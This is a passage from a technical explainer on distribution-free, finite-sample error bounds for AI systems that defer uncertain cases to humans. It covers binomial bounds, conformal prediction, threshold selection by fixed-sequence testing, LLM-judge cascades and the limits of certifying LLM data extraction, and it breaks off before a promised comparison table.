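# Distribution-free guarantees on error rates for systems that defer to humans: how they are built and what they prove

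## Deferring systems and what a guarantee on their errors says

A deferring system decides some cases automatically and passes the others to a person. An online platform might let a classifier handle most hate-speech decisions and send a small share to human moderators. A hospital might let a model diagnose some patients while doctors diagnose the rest. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) uses both as its leading examples. Researchers have studied classifiers with a "reject option" since the 1950s, and the current literature also calls the subject selective classification or learning to defer.

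Deferral lowers the machine's error rate only if the machine keeps the cases it gets right. Operators usually want to check this before they deploy the system, but they have only a limited number of cases with known answers. Several statistical methods use these cases to compute an upper bound on how often the system will err, a bound that holds for any distribution of the data.

In a negligence claim, a court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, roughly the care a prudent person would have taken in the same circumstances. An operator whose system has injured someone might offer such a bound as evidence that it measured the risk of wrong automatic decisions and kept that risk below a stated level.

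### The parts of a deferring system

Every case passes through the same sequence. A predictor, usually a trained model, proposes an answer. A confidence score attaches a number to that answer, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. The system then compares the score with a threshold that the operator has set. If the score reaches the threshold, the proposed answer becomes the final decision and the case is an accepted case. If the score falls short, the case is a deferred case and a human decides it. The automation rate is the share of cases that the machine accepts. (Many papers call it "coverage", a word that has another meaning in the theory of prediction sets.)

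*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) defines the system as only the predictor, score and threshold, which suits benchmarking classifiers. Palomba and colleagues also include the human, which is necessary for measuring how often final decisions are wrong.

An accurate model can have a poor confidence score. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven small language models to state a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. One of them, Gemma3-12B, answered 89.2% of a set of grade-school science questions correctly, but its stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones (0.509 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Raising the threshold on such a model defers right and wrong answers at nearly the same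 rate, so humans handle more cases while accuracy on the rest hardly improves. The score doesn't have to be a probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, assume nothing about the score and use it only to rank cases. Their guarantee still holds if the ranking is bad, but the operator may get a bound far from the one they wanted.

### Three error rates from one table

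Suppose 1,000 cases reach a deferring system, the machine accepts 600 of them, and someone later determines the correct answer for every case.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted cases (machine decides) | 582 | 18 | 600 |
| Deferred cases (human decides) | 368 | 32 | 400 |
| All cases | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

A vendor and an auditor can correctly report different error rates from this table, depending on which definition they use. The accepted-case error rate is the machine's errors divided by the cases it accepted (18/600, or 3.0%). The per-case harm rate is the machine's errors divided by all cases received (18/1,000, or 1.8%). The whole-system error rate is all wrong final decisions, 18 by the machine and 32 by the human, divided by all cases received (50/1,000, or 5.0%).

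The per-case harm rate equals the accepted-case error rate times the automation rate (0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018), so it can be low just because the system accepts few cases. A system that accepted 50 of the 1,000 cases and got 18 of them wrong would have the same per-case harm rate of 1.8%, but an accepted-case error rate of 36%.

Which rate to bound depends on who will use it and for what. A patient whose scan the machine has read alone will want the accepted-case error rate. Traub and colleagues call this rate "selective risk" and recommend it for communicating with such a patient. For comparing systems across many thresholds, they propose the per-case harm rate, which they call "generalized risk", because it reflects the risk of an undetected failure for any incoming case, before anyone knows whether the machine will accept it. The whole-system error rate matters to whoever is responsible for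 final outcomes.

The rates also behave differently when the operator raises the threshold. The per-case harm rate can only fall or stay the same, since cases drop out of the numerator while the denominator stays at 1,000. The accepted-case error rate can rise, because the cases that drop out may be mostly ones the machine got right. Its denominator is also random, because nobody knows in advance how many cases the machine will accept. Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, identify this randomness as why the accepted-case error rate is harder to bound. They certify a minimum automation rate alongside the error rate, since a system that accepts almost nothing can meet an error target and still be useless.

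### The calibration set and what it must resemble

To bound any of these rates, an operator needs a calibration set, which is a set of cases with known right answers that were not used to train the model. Models tend to do better on the cases they learned from, so errors counted on training data would understate the true rate. Yu and Liu split their data into three parts. They use the first to train the predictor and the confidence score, and the second to fix the candidate thresholds and the targets. They use the third only once, to produce the certificate (a written record of the bound and the conditions under which it holds).

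The calibration set must also resemble future cases. The formal condition is exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence of cases as exchangeable if every permutation of it has the same joint distribution. If the calibration cases were shuffled together with the future ones, no statistical test could detect the change. Random draws from a single archive meet this condition, even when they are made without replacement and so are not independent. A calibration set of last year's scans generally fails it if the future cases are next year's scans from a new machine.

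These guarantees are described as distribution-free and finite-sample. "Distribution-free" means that the guarantee holds for every possible distribution of the data. It does not require errors to follow a bell curve or the model to be good, though a bad model leads to a low automation rate or no usable threshold. "Finite-sample" means that the guarantee holds at the sample size in hand, whereas many textbook formulas hold only in the limit of very large samples. The difference is largest when errors are rare. For example, if 60 cases contain no errors, the usual normal-approximation interval for the error rate has zero width, as if the true rate were exactly zero.

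### Average and high-probability guarantees

An operator works from one calibration set, and another draw would have given somewhat different numbers. An average guarantee bounds the error rate averaged over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so the rate for a particular set may exceed the bound. A high-probability guarantee bounds the rate for all but a small fraction of unlucky sets. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the true rate is at most α. The tolerance α is the highest error rate allowed, and the failure allowance δ is the highest probability allowed of drawing an unlucky set.

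Average guarantees come chiefly from conformal prediction, a method that outputs a set of possible answers and controls how often the set contains the right one (the other meaning of "coverage"). With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the method scores each case by how badly the right answer fits the model's output, sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as a cutoff. For a new case, the prediction set contains every answer that scores no higher than the cutoff. Under exchangeability, the score of the new case's right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so, ties aside, it falls within the cutoff with probability 90%. This argument uses only ranks, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how the data are distributed.

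That 90% is an average over calibration sets. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for independent cases, the coverage from any one set follows a Beta distribution around the target, with a standard deviation of √(α(1 − α)/(n + 2)) for n calibration cases. For a 90% target and n = 1,000, the standard deviation is about one percentage point, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) puts typical coverage between 88% and 92%. For n = 100, the standard deviation is three points. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) compares the same two sizes on synthetic data and concludes that with 100 cases the average guarantee no longer indicates the coverage a user will get.

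Even with 1,000 calibration cases, close to half of all calibration sets give slightly less than the target. An operator who calibrates once depends on a single set, as does anyone the system's errors injure. A high-probability guarantee is therefore more natural as evidence about a particular deployed system.

Guaranteeing with high probability that the miss rate stays within tolerance requires little extra data. Angelopoulos and colleagues do this by running the same procedure with a stricter nominal target. For 1,000 cases, a tolerance of 10% and a failure allowance of 5%, the nominal miss rate drops to about 8.5%. However, the proof requires a stronger assumption than exchangeability, namely that the cases are drawn independently from one distribution. In practice, the danger is clustered cases. Fifty-nine pages from one patient's file provide much less evidence than one page from each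 of fifty-nine patients, although both count as fifty-nine cases.

### The exact binomial bound

A confidence bound that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934 gives a high-probability guarantee on the error rate among accepted cases, provided the operator fixed the threshold before looking at the calibration labels. Choosing among many thresholds on the same labels requires a correction.

Let n be the number of accepted cases in the calibration set, k the number of wrong ones among them, and p the unknown true accepted-case error rate. If the cases are independent, k follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. The upper bound b is the error rate at which a result as good as the observed one, k errors or fewer, would have had probability exactly δ. It solves

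Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, with j running from 0 to k,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j cases out of n.

The bound fails when b is below p. Because b increases with k, this happens only when k is at most m, the largest count whose bound is below p. By construction, if the true error rate equalled the bound for m, the probability of m or fewer errors would be δ. The true rate p is higher than that bound, so the probability of m or fewer errors is less than δ. The bound therefore fails with probability below δ, whatever the value of p.

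The proof must also account for n being random. Geifman and El-Yaniv do this by conditioning on n, the number of accepted cases. Given n, those cases are independent draws from the population of cases that the machine accepts, so the failure probability stays below δ for each possible n and hence overall. *Learn then Test* (2021), by Angelopoulos, Bates and others, uses the same approach, counting errors only among the cases that pass the threshold and applying the exact binomial tail to that count. Geifman and El-Yaniv also note that no numerical bound is tighter than the binomial one in this setting; closed-form alternatives such as Hoeffding's inequality approximate it and are somewhat looser.

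If the 1,000 cases in the table above were a calibration set, 18 errors among 600 accepted cases would give a bound of about 4.4% at δ = 5%. The operator could certify a tolerance of 5% but not 4%, even though the observed error rate is 3%.

Anyone who has n, k and δ can repeat the calculation, and doing so is sometimes worthwhile. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, Geifman and El-Yaniv calibrated on about 5,000 images. At their strictest setting, the machine accepted 78.2% of these and erred on 0.79% of the accepted ones, or roughly 31 errors in 3,900 cases. They report an upper bound of 0.99% with a failure allowance of 0.1%. For those counts, the equation above gives a bound of about 1.3%, before any correction for the choice of threshold, and a bound of 0.99% corresponds to a failure allowance closer to 12%. A reader given only the final percentage could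 not have noticed this discrepancy. The theorem does not depend on these figures, and the error rate on separate test images was 0.92%, below both bounds.

### How many labelled cases the bound needs

If the accepted calibration cases contain no error, the sum shrinks to its first term, (1 − b)ⁿ = δ. The bound then meets the tolerance α exactly when

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

With δ = 5%, this requires 59 accepted cases for a tolerance α of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The number is close to 3/α, so a tolerance ten times stricter requires about ten times as many cases.

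The number 59 also appears in reactor safety analysis. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) describes the 0.95/0.95 method, in which an analyst runs a calculation 59 times on randomly drawn states of the plant and takes the largest result as a limit. With 95% confidence, that limit covers 95% of all possible results. The same work gives 90 runs for 99% confidence, and 459 if the limit must also cover 99% of results. Raising the confidence therefore takes far less extra data than reducing the share of results allowed to exceed the limit.

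The figures also assume no errors among the accepted cases. At a tolerance of 5%, one error raises the number of accepted cases needed from 59 to 93, and three errors raise it to 153. Even a system with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of making no errors in 59 accepted cases. Pál and Makai, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, make a related criticism of the reactor method, that repeating the 59 runs has a non-negligible probability of giving a higher limit. Ignoring ties, that probability is one half, because the runs are exchangeable and the largest of the 118 results is equally likely to fall in either batch.

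An operator who wants a good chance of passing therefore needs far more cases than the minimum. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) proposes the same binomial bound as the basis of a regulatory claim, with a tolerance of 5% and a failure allowance of 2.5%. An audit of 400 cases can then pass with at most 11 failures, an observed rate of 2.75%. He calculates that a system with a true failure rate of 2% needs 312 cases for an 80% chance of certification, compared with the zero-error minimum of 72 at the same settings.

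All these counts refer to accepted cases. If the operator labels cases as they come, the number of labels is the number of accepted cases divided by the automation rate:

| Tolerance (δ = 5%, no errors) | Accepted cases needed | Labels at 80% automation | Labels at 50% | Labels at 20% | Labels at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 118 | 295 | 1,180 |
| 1% | 299 | 374 | 598 | 1,495 | 5,980 |
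| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 | 14,975 | 59,900 |

These are expected numbers, so a given sample may contain too few accepted cases. At 20% automation, 295 labelled cases include the required 59 accepted ones only about half the time. The operator needs about 355 for a 95% chance.

Computing confidence scores requires no labels, so an operator who has already fixed the threshold can reduce labelling costs by running the system on unlabelled cases and paying experts to label only those the machine accepts. A low automation rate then increases the number of cases the operator must collect, but not the number experts must label. The saving is smaller if the threshold has yet to be chosen, and a bound on the whole-system error rate requires labels for deferred cases as well.

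Shen's experiment shows how a small calibration set limits what can be certified. Eleven models were each tested on two question sets, giving 22 pairs of model and question set, with 200 calibration questions per pair and δ = 5%. The procedure certified three pairs at a tolerance of 20% and none at 10%. At 10%, a fixed threshold that accepts all 200 questions can be certified only with 12 or fewer errors, and Shen's correction for choosing among thresholds lowers that limit. The most accurate pair made errors on 8.1% of the test questions it accepted, or about 16 in 200. Its error rate was probably below 10%, but 200 labels were too few to prove it.

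### What the bound leaves open

A 5% bound on the accepted-case error rate applies to the average over accepted cases, so a given patient's own chance of a wrong answer may be close to zero or close to one half. A cleverer method would not remove this limit. For prediction sets, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when cases vary continuously, any method that guaranteed 90% coverage for each individual kind of case, under every distribution, would have to include any given answer, even an absurd one, at least 90% of the time. This is because the sample almost never contains another case exactly like the new one, and without further assumptions we cannot use the data to rule out that the correct answer changes abruptly there.

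An average can also hide a high failure rate in a subgroup. deVadoss gives the example of a system that fails on 2% of cases in general but on 15% of cases in a subgroup that makes up one case in a hundred. An audit of 400 cases has an 85% chance of certifying this system at a tolerance of 5%, even though the subgroup's failure rate is three times that. Calibrating each group separately restores a guarantee for each one if the groups are few and known beforehand, but each group then needs a full sample of its own. deVadoss puts the total needed for this subgroup at 31,200 cases when sampling at random from the whole stream.

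The bound also no longer applies when the cases differ from those used for calibration. Shen applied thresholds selected on the science questions to TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to invite common misconceptions. All five models tested exceeded the 20% tolerance, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points, and no one could have predicted this from the original calibration data.

Finally, the bound does not take the human's answers into account. Suppose the operator of the system in the table raises the threshold, so that the machine accepts 500 cases and gets 10 wrong. Of the 100 newly deferred cases, the machine had gotten 8 wrong, and the human gets 12 wrong. The error rate on accepted cases falls from 3.0% to 2.0%, but the error rate of the whole system rises from 5.0% to 5.4%.

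## Language-model judges that escalate: choosing the threshold

Developers of language models often need to know which of two texts people would prefer, but they have far more pairs than they can pay people to compare, so they commonly ask another language model. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) turns such a judge into a deferring system. A cheap model compares the two texts first. If its confidence is below a threshold, a stronger model takes over, and if no model is confident enough, the system leaves the pair to a person. An error is a verdict that differs from the human one. With probability at least 1 − δ over calibration sets, the judges agree with people on at least a fraction 1 − α of the pairs they decide.

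The exact binomial bound in the previous section requires the operator to fix the threshold before seeing the calibration labels. Few operators can do this well, because a sensible threshold depends on how often the model errs at each level of confidence. They therefore want to use the calibration labels to choose the threshold as well as to test it.

### A confidence score from simulated annotators

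The simplest confidence score is the probability that the model assigns to the answer it prefers. Jung and colleagues found that this score was much too high. On AlpacaEval, a collection of chatbot answers with human preferences, the average gap between GPT-4-turbo's confidence and its rate of agreement with humans was 21.7 percentage points.

Their replacement imitates a panel of people. The operator collects past choices from several annotators, typically up to five choices from each of up to five people. The operator gives the model one annotator's choices as examples, and the model estimates the probability that each of the two new texts is the preferred one. The operator repeats this for every annotator and averages the probabilities. The text with the higher average becomes the verdict, and that average is the confidence score. If the simulated annotators disagree, the score falls towards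 one half.

This reduced the gap on AlpacaEval to 9.5 points, but imitating particular people explains only part of the improvement. When Jung and colleagues gave the examples random labels, the gap was still only 11.3 points. A threshold uses only the ranking of cases, so the more relevant figure is how often a right verdict outranks a wrong one. On AlpacaEval, this rose from 64% to 72% with real labels and to 70.5% with random ones. On TL;DR, a collection of summaries of Reddit posts, it rose from 73.1% to 75.5% with real labels but only to 73.4% with random ones.

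### Why the best-looking threshold misleads

A lower threshold automates more pairs, so an operator will look for the lowest one that passes. Suppose they compute the bound at twenty thresholds with δ = 5%. Each threshold whose true error rate exceeds the tolerance has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, and one such pass is enough for the operator to deploy a bad threshold. If all twenty were bad and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false pass would be 1 − (1 − 0.05)²⁰, or 64%, by the formula in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. Thresholds tested on one calibration set share most of their cases, so the real chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

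For comparison, Jung and colleagues tried a cruder rule, taking the lowest threshold at which the observed disagreement rate on the calibration set was within the tolerance, with no margin for sampling error. With GPT-4-turbo as the only judge, this rule met the target in 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of TL;DR and in 54.4% on Chatbot Arena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

### Dividing the failure allowance, or testing in order

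For each candidate threshold, *Learn then Test* tests the null hypothesis that the true error rate exceeds α. The p-value is the probability of seeing at most the observed number of errors if the true rate were exactly α, and a threshold passes at level δ when its p-value is at most δ. For error counts, this is the same as requiring the exact binomial upper bound on the error rate to be at most α. The operator also has to keep the probability of any false pass across all the thresholds below δ. If they do, they may deploy any threshold that passed, for any reason, including its automation rate on the same data.

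The simplest way to achieve this is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each of the N thresholds at level δ/N. The probability of at least one false pass cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, which is at most δ, even if the tests are dependent.

In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv used a binary search to reduce the number of tests. Their procedure sorts the m calibration cases by confidence and tests the threshold in the middle. If the threshold passes, the search moves to looser thresholds, and if it fails, to stricter ones. The search takes about log₂ m steps, so each test gets δ divided by that number. With 5,000 cases, there are thirteen tests instead of up to 5,000. Their proof treats the thirteen thresholds as fixed in advance, although each result determines which threshold comes next. The reasoning still works if the true error rate never falls as the threshold gets looser.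 If a threshold whose true error rate is within the target fails by chance, the search moves to stricter thresholds, which also meet the target. The first false pass can therefore happen only if every earlier result was correct, and the sequence of thresholds that correct results would produce is fixed and has at most thirteen tests.

Fixed-sequence testing, which Jung and colleagues use, avoids dividing δ. The operator orders the thresholds before seeing any calibration labels, usually from strictest to loosest. They then test each threshold in turn at the full δ and stop at the first failure. They can deploy the last threshold that passed.

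Running many tests at the full δ requires no correction, and *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) gives a short proof. The procedure must pass the first threshold in the order whose true error rate exceeds α before it can pass any other such threshold, and the chance of passing that first one is at most δ. If no threshold has a true error rate above α, no false pass is possible. The proof doesn't require the error rate to rise steadily as the threshold falls. A poor order reduces how much the operator can automate but does not invalidate the guarantee.

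### Five thresholds, worked through

Suppose an operator has 500 labelled pairs, a tolerance of 10% and a failure allowance of 5%. A threshold of 0.5 accepts everything, because the preferred text always scores at least 0.5.

| Threshold | Accepted pairs | Errors | Observed error rate | p-value | Test at δ/5 = 1% | Fixed sequence at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 2 | 2.0% | 0.2% | Pass | Pass |
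| 0.8 | 200 | 9 | 4.5% | 0.4% | Pass | Pass |
| 0.7 | 300 | 20 | 6.7% | 2.9% | Fail | Pass |
| 0.6 | 400 | 31 | 7.8% | 7.5% | Fail | Fail, stop |
| 0.5 | 500 | 38 | 7.6% | 3.9% | Fail | Not tested |

An operator who ignored the problem would see a p-value of 3.9% in the last row and automate everything. If the operator divides δ by five, the loosest certified threshold is 0.8, which automates 40% of cases. Fixed-sequence testing certifies a threshold of 0.7, which automates 60%.

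An operator who had committed to 0.5 before seeing any labels could have certified it with the same 38 errors. The counts alone therefore don't establish whether a certificate is valid. An auditor also needs to know which thresholds the operator considered and when the operator fixed their order.

Fixed-sequence testing can fail when it starts with too strict a threshold. At these settings, a threshold needs at least 29 accepted pairs to pass even with no errors, so a sequence that starts with a threshold accepting 20 pairs stops immediately and certifies no threshold. *ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) avoids this by starting at the first threshold that accepts enough pairs for an error-free result to pass. The proof still applies because this choice uses only the number of accepted pairs, not their labels. *Learn then Test* also allows several starting points, with δ divided among them.

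Shen uses small models that state their own confidence, and divides δ by the number of distinct confidence values. The models used about twenty values on average, so a typical test ran at a level of 0.25%. At that level and a tolerance of 10%, a threshold that accepts all 200 calibration questions can have at most 8 errors, compared with 12 for a threshold fixed in advance. Fixed-sequence testing would have kept the limit at 12 if all the stricter thresholds had passed first. The three pairs that Shen did certify had automation rates of 99.8% and 93.3% on the science questions, but 43.6% on TruthfulQA.

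Shen also uses the calibration labels to convert stated confidence into realistic probabilities. This is harmless if the conversion preserves the order of the scores, because every threshold then accepts the same cases as before. But isotonic regression, a popular conversion method, merges neighbouring scores according to the labels. If it were used, the candidate thresholds would depend on the labels, and Shen's proof would no longer cover them.

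### One guarantee for several judges

The cascade in *Trust or Escalate* runs from Mistral-7B to GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-4-turbo, each with its own threshold. The operator calibrates the first judge on all the calibration pairs, with a failure allowance of δ/3. They then remove the pairs it accepted and calibrate the second judge on the rest, again with δ/3. They repeat this for the third. Removing the accepted pairs is necessary because the second judge will only receive pairs that the first did not accept, so its error rate on easier pairs is irrelevant.

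The cascade's error rate is an average of the three judges' rates, weighted by how many pairs each decides, so it cannot exceed the worst of the three. All three rates are within α unless a calibration fails, which happens with probability at most δ. This guarantee requires each judge to pass a stricter test than a single judge would. At a tolerance of 10% and δ = 10%, the minimum number of error-free accepted pairs rises from 22 for a single judge to 33 for each judge in the cascade.

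The published proof has a gap. Its argument for the second judge assumes that the first judge's threshold is fixed, but the labels determined that threshold, and some of the pairs that made a looser threshold fail are then used to calibrate the second judge. Calibrating each judge on separate pairs would close the gap but require more labels.

### What the models of 2024 achieved

Jung and colleagues set δ at 10% and repeated each experiment on 1,000 random splits into calibration and test pairs.

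| Dataset | Calibration pairs | Target agreement | Automation rate | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (summaries) | 500 | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 500 | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J (mixed tasks, ties allowed) | 392 | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

When GPT-4-turbo judged every pair alone, it agreed with people on about 78% of Chatbot Arena pairs and 63.2% of Auto-J pairs. The cascade reached higher agreement by declining to judge the harder pairs, and it used GPT-4-turbo for only 17.5% of its Chatbot Arena verdicts. Even a cascade without GPT-4-turbo met an 80% agreement target on that dataset in 90.8% of runs, with an automation rate of 68.3%. The savings depend on the number of simulated annotators, since each one adds a call to the model. With five, the Chatbot Arena cascade at the 85% target cost 2.8 times as much as calling GPT-4-turbo once per pair,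 and with one it cost about two thirds as much.

The 63.2% automation rate on Chatbot Arena looks higher than the method should allow. It corresponds to about 316 of the 500 calibration pairs. Even if a single judge had decided all of them with the full 10% failure allowance, the exact bound would permit at most 38 disagreements, or 12%. Judgments accepted at thresholds chosen this way should therefore agree with people about 88% of the time on average, but Jung and colleagues report an average of 85.8%. An operator who follows the procedure as written should probably expect to automate less than 63% of pairs.

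They also calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another. At least 90% of runs still met each target, although automation at the 85% target fell to 55.4%. The theorem does not cover this change, which was mild because the test pairs came from the same collection of conversations and human preferences as the calibration pairs.

All three judges are now old models. Newer ones would give different automation rates, and any change of model requires a new calibration.

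### When calibration cases are near-copies

These bounds rely on independent cases, but test collections often contain clusters of questions generated from one template. Ding and colleagues faced this problem in *ThinkJev* (October 2026), where a model answers multiple-choice questions directly if it is confident and otherwise reasons at length first. They choose the threshold for direct answers by fixed-sequence testing, but count each template as one case and scale the error count down in proportion, rounding up.

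For example, suppose a threshold accepts 600 questions from 200 templates, with 12 errors. Treating the questions as independent gives an upper bound of 3.2% at δ = 5%. Using the number of templates as the sample size, with the same 2% error rate, gives 4 errors in 200 and a bound of 4.5%, so the threshold can no longer be certified at a tolerance of 4%. This adjustment is exactly right when every template supplies the same number of questions and the model gets all of a template's questions right or all of them wrong. It is usually conservative when errors within a template are less strongly correlated. But if a few templates supply most of the questions, the number of templates also overstates the evidence, and no proof covers the result. Drawing one question at random from each template would restore the exact bound, but for an error rate that weights all templates equally.

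Counting this way makes strict targets harder to certify. The 299 error-free cases needed for a tolerance of 1% must now come from 299 different templates, and three of the four models tested had no certified threshold at that level. At 5%, Qwen3.5-27B answered 24.5% of 8,359 test questions directly, with an error rate of 3.9%. Of the ten thresholds certified across all models and targets, one had an error rate above its target on the test questions (10.5% against 10%). Ding and colleagues report this as a violation, but it is weak evidence against the method because the excess is within sampling error and each certificate is allowed a 5% chance of failing.

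### Tuning two thresholds at once

Some systems have a second setting to tune. In the image classifiers that Yu and Liu tested in June 2026, one threshold controls how many candidate labels an answer contains and another determines which images the system answers. Pairs of thresholds have no obvious order from strict to loose, so fixed-sequence testing is less natural. Yu and Liu divide δ among all m pairs in a grid, then divide each pair's share among separate bounds, because their certificate covers the error rate, a minimum automation rate and the net benefit of answering.

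The division costs less than one might expect, because the required sample grows only with the logarithm of m. Their condition is

n ≥ 32 ln(32m/δ) / π,

where π is the minimum automation rate. With 35 pairs, δ = 5% and a minimum of 1%, this requires about 32,000 cases. Doubling the grid to 70 pairs raises the requirement by only 7%. The low minimum automation rate is much more expensive, since raising it from 1% to 10% would cut the sample to about 3,200. If no pair passes, the procedure returns "infeasible" and the operator deploys nothing. This happened in one of 30 runs on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. In the other 29 the median certified automation rate was 22%, at a tolerance of 10% for the average share of wrongly labelled pixels.

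### What agreement with people means

Preferences have no independently correct answer, so Jung and colleagues use human labels to define one. On TL;DR, where several annotators labelled each pair, the right answer is the majority's choice. A verdict that matches three annotators out of five therefore counts the same as one that matches all five. Chatbot Arena and Auto-J have only one human label per pair, so that label counts as the right answer.

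Two certificates of "90% human agreement" can therefore mean different things. Suppose a judge matches the majority on 90% of the pairs it accepts, and 90% of people side with the majority on every pair. The judge then agrees with a randomly chosen person on only 82% of those pairs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Even a judge that always matched the majority would agree with a randomly chosen person only 90% of the time, so a 95% target measured against single labels could not be met unless the judge declined the contested pairs.

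To measure how contested the pairs were, Jung and colleagues had three to five new annotators label each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs. On average, 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs the cascade accepted, and 81.5% on pairs it declined. The difference supports their claim that the cascade defers where people disagree. But 81.5% indicates less consensus than it seems to, because small panels often produce large majorities by chance. If annotators tossed coins, an average of 75% would side with the majority in panels of three, and 69% in panels of five.

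Labels on contested pairs are also partly random. If 60% of people prefer one text, a majority of a three-person panel will choose the other about 35% of the time. The guarantee still holds if the same kind of annotators, in panels of the same size and with the same instructions, would label future pairs. An operator who calibrates with crowd workers has no guarantee of agreement with doctors or lawyers.

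Agreement also does not imply that the preferred text is correct. In one example from Jung and colleagues, a user asks who Nikola Tesla was. One chatbot replies only that he was a great electrical engineer. The other writes a full paragraph that refers to Tesla as a woman and credits Tesla with discovering alternating current. Every annotator preferred the paragraph, as did Mistral-7B, so the model's verdict counts as correct.

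## Automated data extraction: how much must be deferred, and what happens when the data change

Companies use language models to pull structured data out of documents, such as the drug names in a clinical note or the account number in a financial filing. People may not notice a wrong value if it is in the right format. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested whether confidence thresholds can bound the error rate among accepted cases in such work. The study used six open-weight models and eight datasets to test extracting names, filling in the fields of JSON records (a common text format for data), answering questions and classifying. Combining models, datasets, confidence scores and error tolerances from 5% to 20% gives 716 configurations.

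The bounds that Kotte compared could certify at most 80 of these. The main obstacle was the models' error rate, which sets a minimum on how many cases any system must defer.

### The minimum deferral share

Let μ be the error rate if the machine accepted every case, α the tolerance for the accepted-case error rate, and p the automation rate. If the system meets its tolerance, errors on accepted cases make up at most αp of all cases. Errors on deferred cases make up at most 1 − p, which happens when the model was wrong on every one of them. Therefore

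μ ≤ αp + (1 − p), which rearranges to 1 − p ≥ (μ − α)/(1 − α).

The largest model Kotte tested, Qwen2.5-72B, had an error rate of 0.24 on CoNLL-2003, a collection of news articles with labelled names. At a tolerance of 10%, the minimum deferral share is (0.24 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 15.6%. The model gets about 240 of every 1,000 documents wrong, and deferring 156 of those leaves 84 errors among 844 accepted documents, just under 10%. The smallest Qwen model had an error rate of 0.42, so it must defer at least 35.6%. On NQ Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, the average error rate was 0.80, and the minimum deferral share is 78%.

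This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for every method, even one that knew the right answers. An operator can estimate μ from labelled cases and rule out an unrealistic target before calibrating, but the estimate needs a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 labelled cases and a 5% failure allowance, Kotte's correction is 4.3 percentage points, so an observed error rate of 24% proves only that the system must defer at least 11.3% of cases.

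### What a weak confidence score adds

A system can defer as little as the minimum only if its confidence score ranks the wrong answers lowest. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 documents have high confidence and 60 of these are wrong, while the other 400 have low confidence and 180 are wrong. If the score can't separate documents within each group, the operator has to defer all 400, or 40% of the total, because the high-confidence group already has an error rate of 10%. If the score carries no information, the operator has to defer everything.

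Most of the scores that Kotte tested were weak. On CoNLL, scores based on the model's token probabilities ranked a better extraction above a worse one only about 54% of the time, where 50% is chance. Asking the model for ten more answers and counting how many matched the first raised this to 71%. In an early run of the study, at a tolerance of 15%, Qwen2.5-14B deferred 35% of the trivia questions in TriviaQA, compared with a minimum of 22%.

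Partial errors also raise the deferred share. For names and JSON fields, Kotte gives each document a loss between 0 (all correct) and 1 (all wrong), and μ is the average loss. Deferring a half-wrong document removes only half an error. If losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, μ is 0.5, and the minimum for a tolerance of 25% is one third. But even a system that ranks documents perfectly must defer half of them, because the best half already has an average loss of 0.25.

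### Three bounds on the same cases

The exact binomial bound applies only when each answer is either right or wrong. For partial losses, where an answer can be partly right, Kotte compares three other bounds, each of which starts from the average loss among n accepted calibration cases. The comparison uses fixed-sequence testing to choose thresholds and allows a failure probability δ of 10%.

Hoeffding's bound adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to this average. This margin doesn't depend on how much the losses vary, so it has to be wide enough for losses that vary as much as possible.

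The empirical Bernstein bound uses the observed variance v of the losses. It adds √(2v ln(2/δ)/n), plus a further 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)) because v is itself an estimate.

The betting bound is based on an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the average loss is below α. After a case with loss r, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1 + κ(α − r), where the stake κ is between 0 and 0.5 and depends only on earlier cases. If the true average loss is α or more, the gambler's expected wealth cannot grow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ. If it were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 1/δ would have an expected wealth above one unit, which is impossible. A threshold passes if the wealth ends at 10 or more. Because the result depends on the order of the cases, Kotte tries 22 orders and uses the lowest final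 wealth.

The table shows these bounds for an invented set of 100 accepted cases and for one of Kotte's examples, a set of 222 trivia questions. Both have right-or-wrong answers, so the exact bound is available for comparison.

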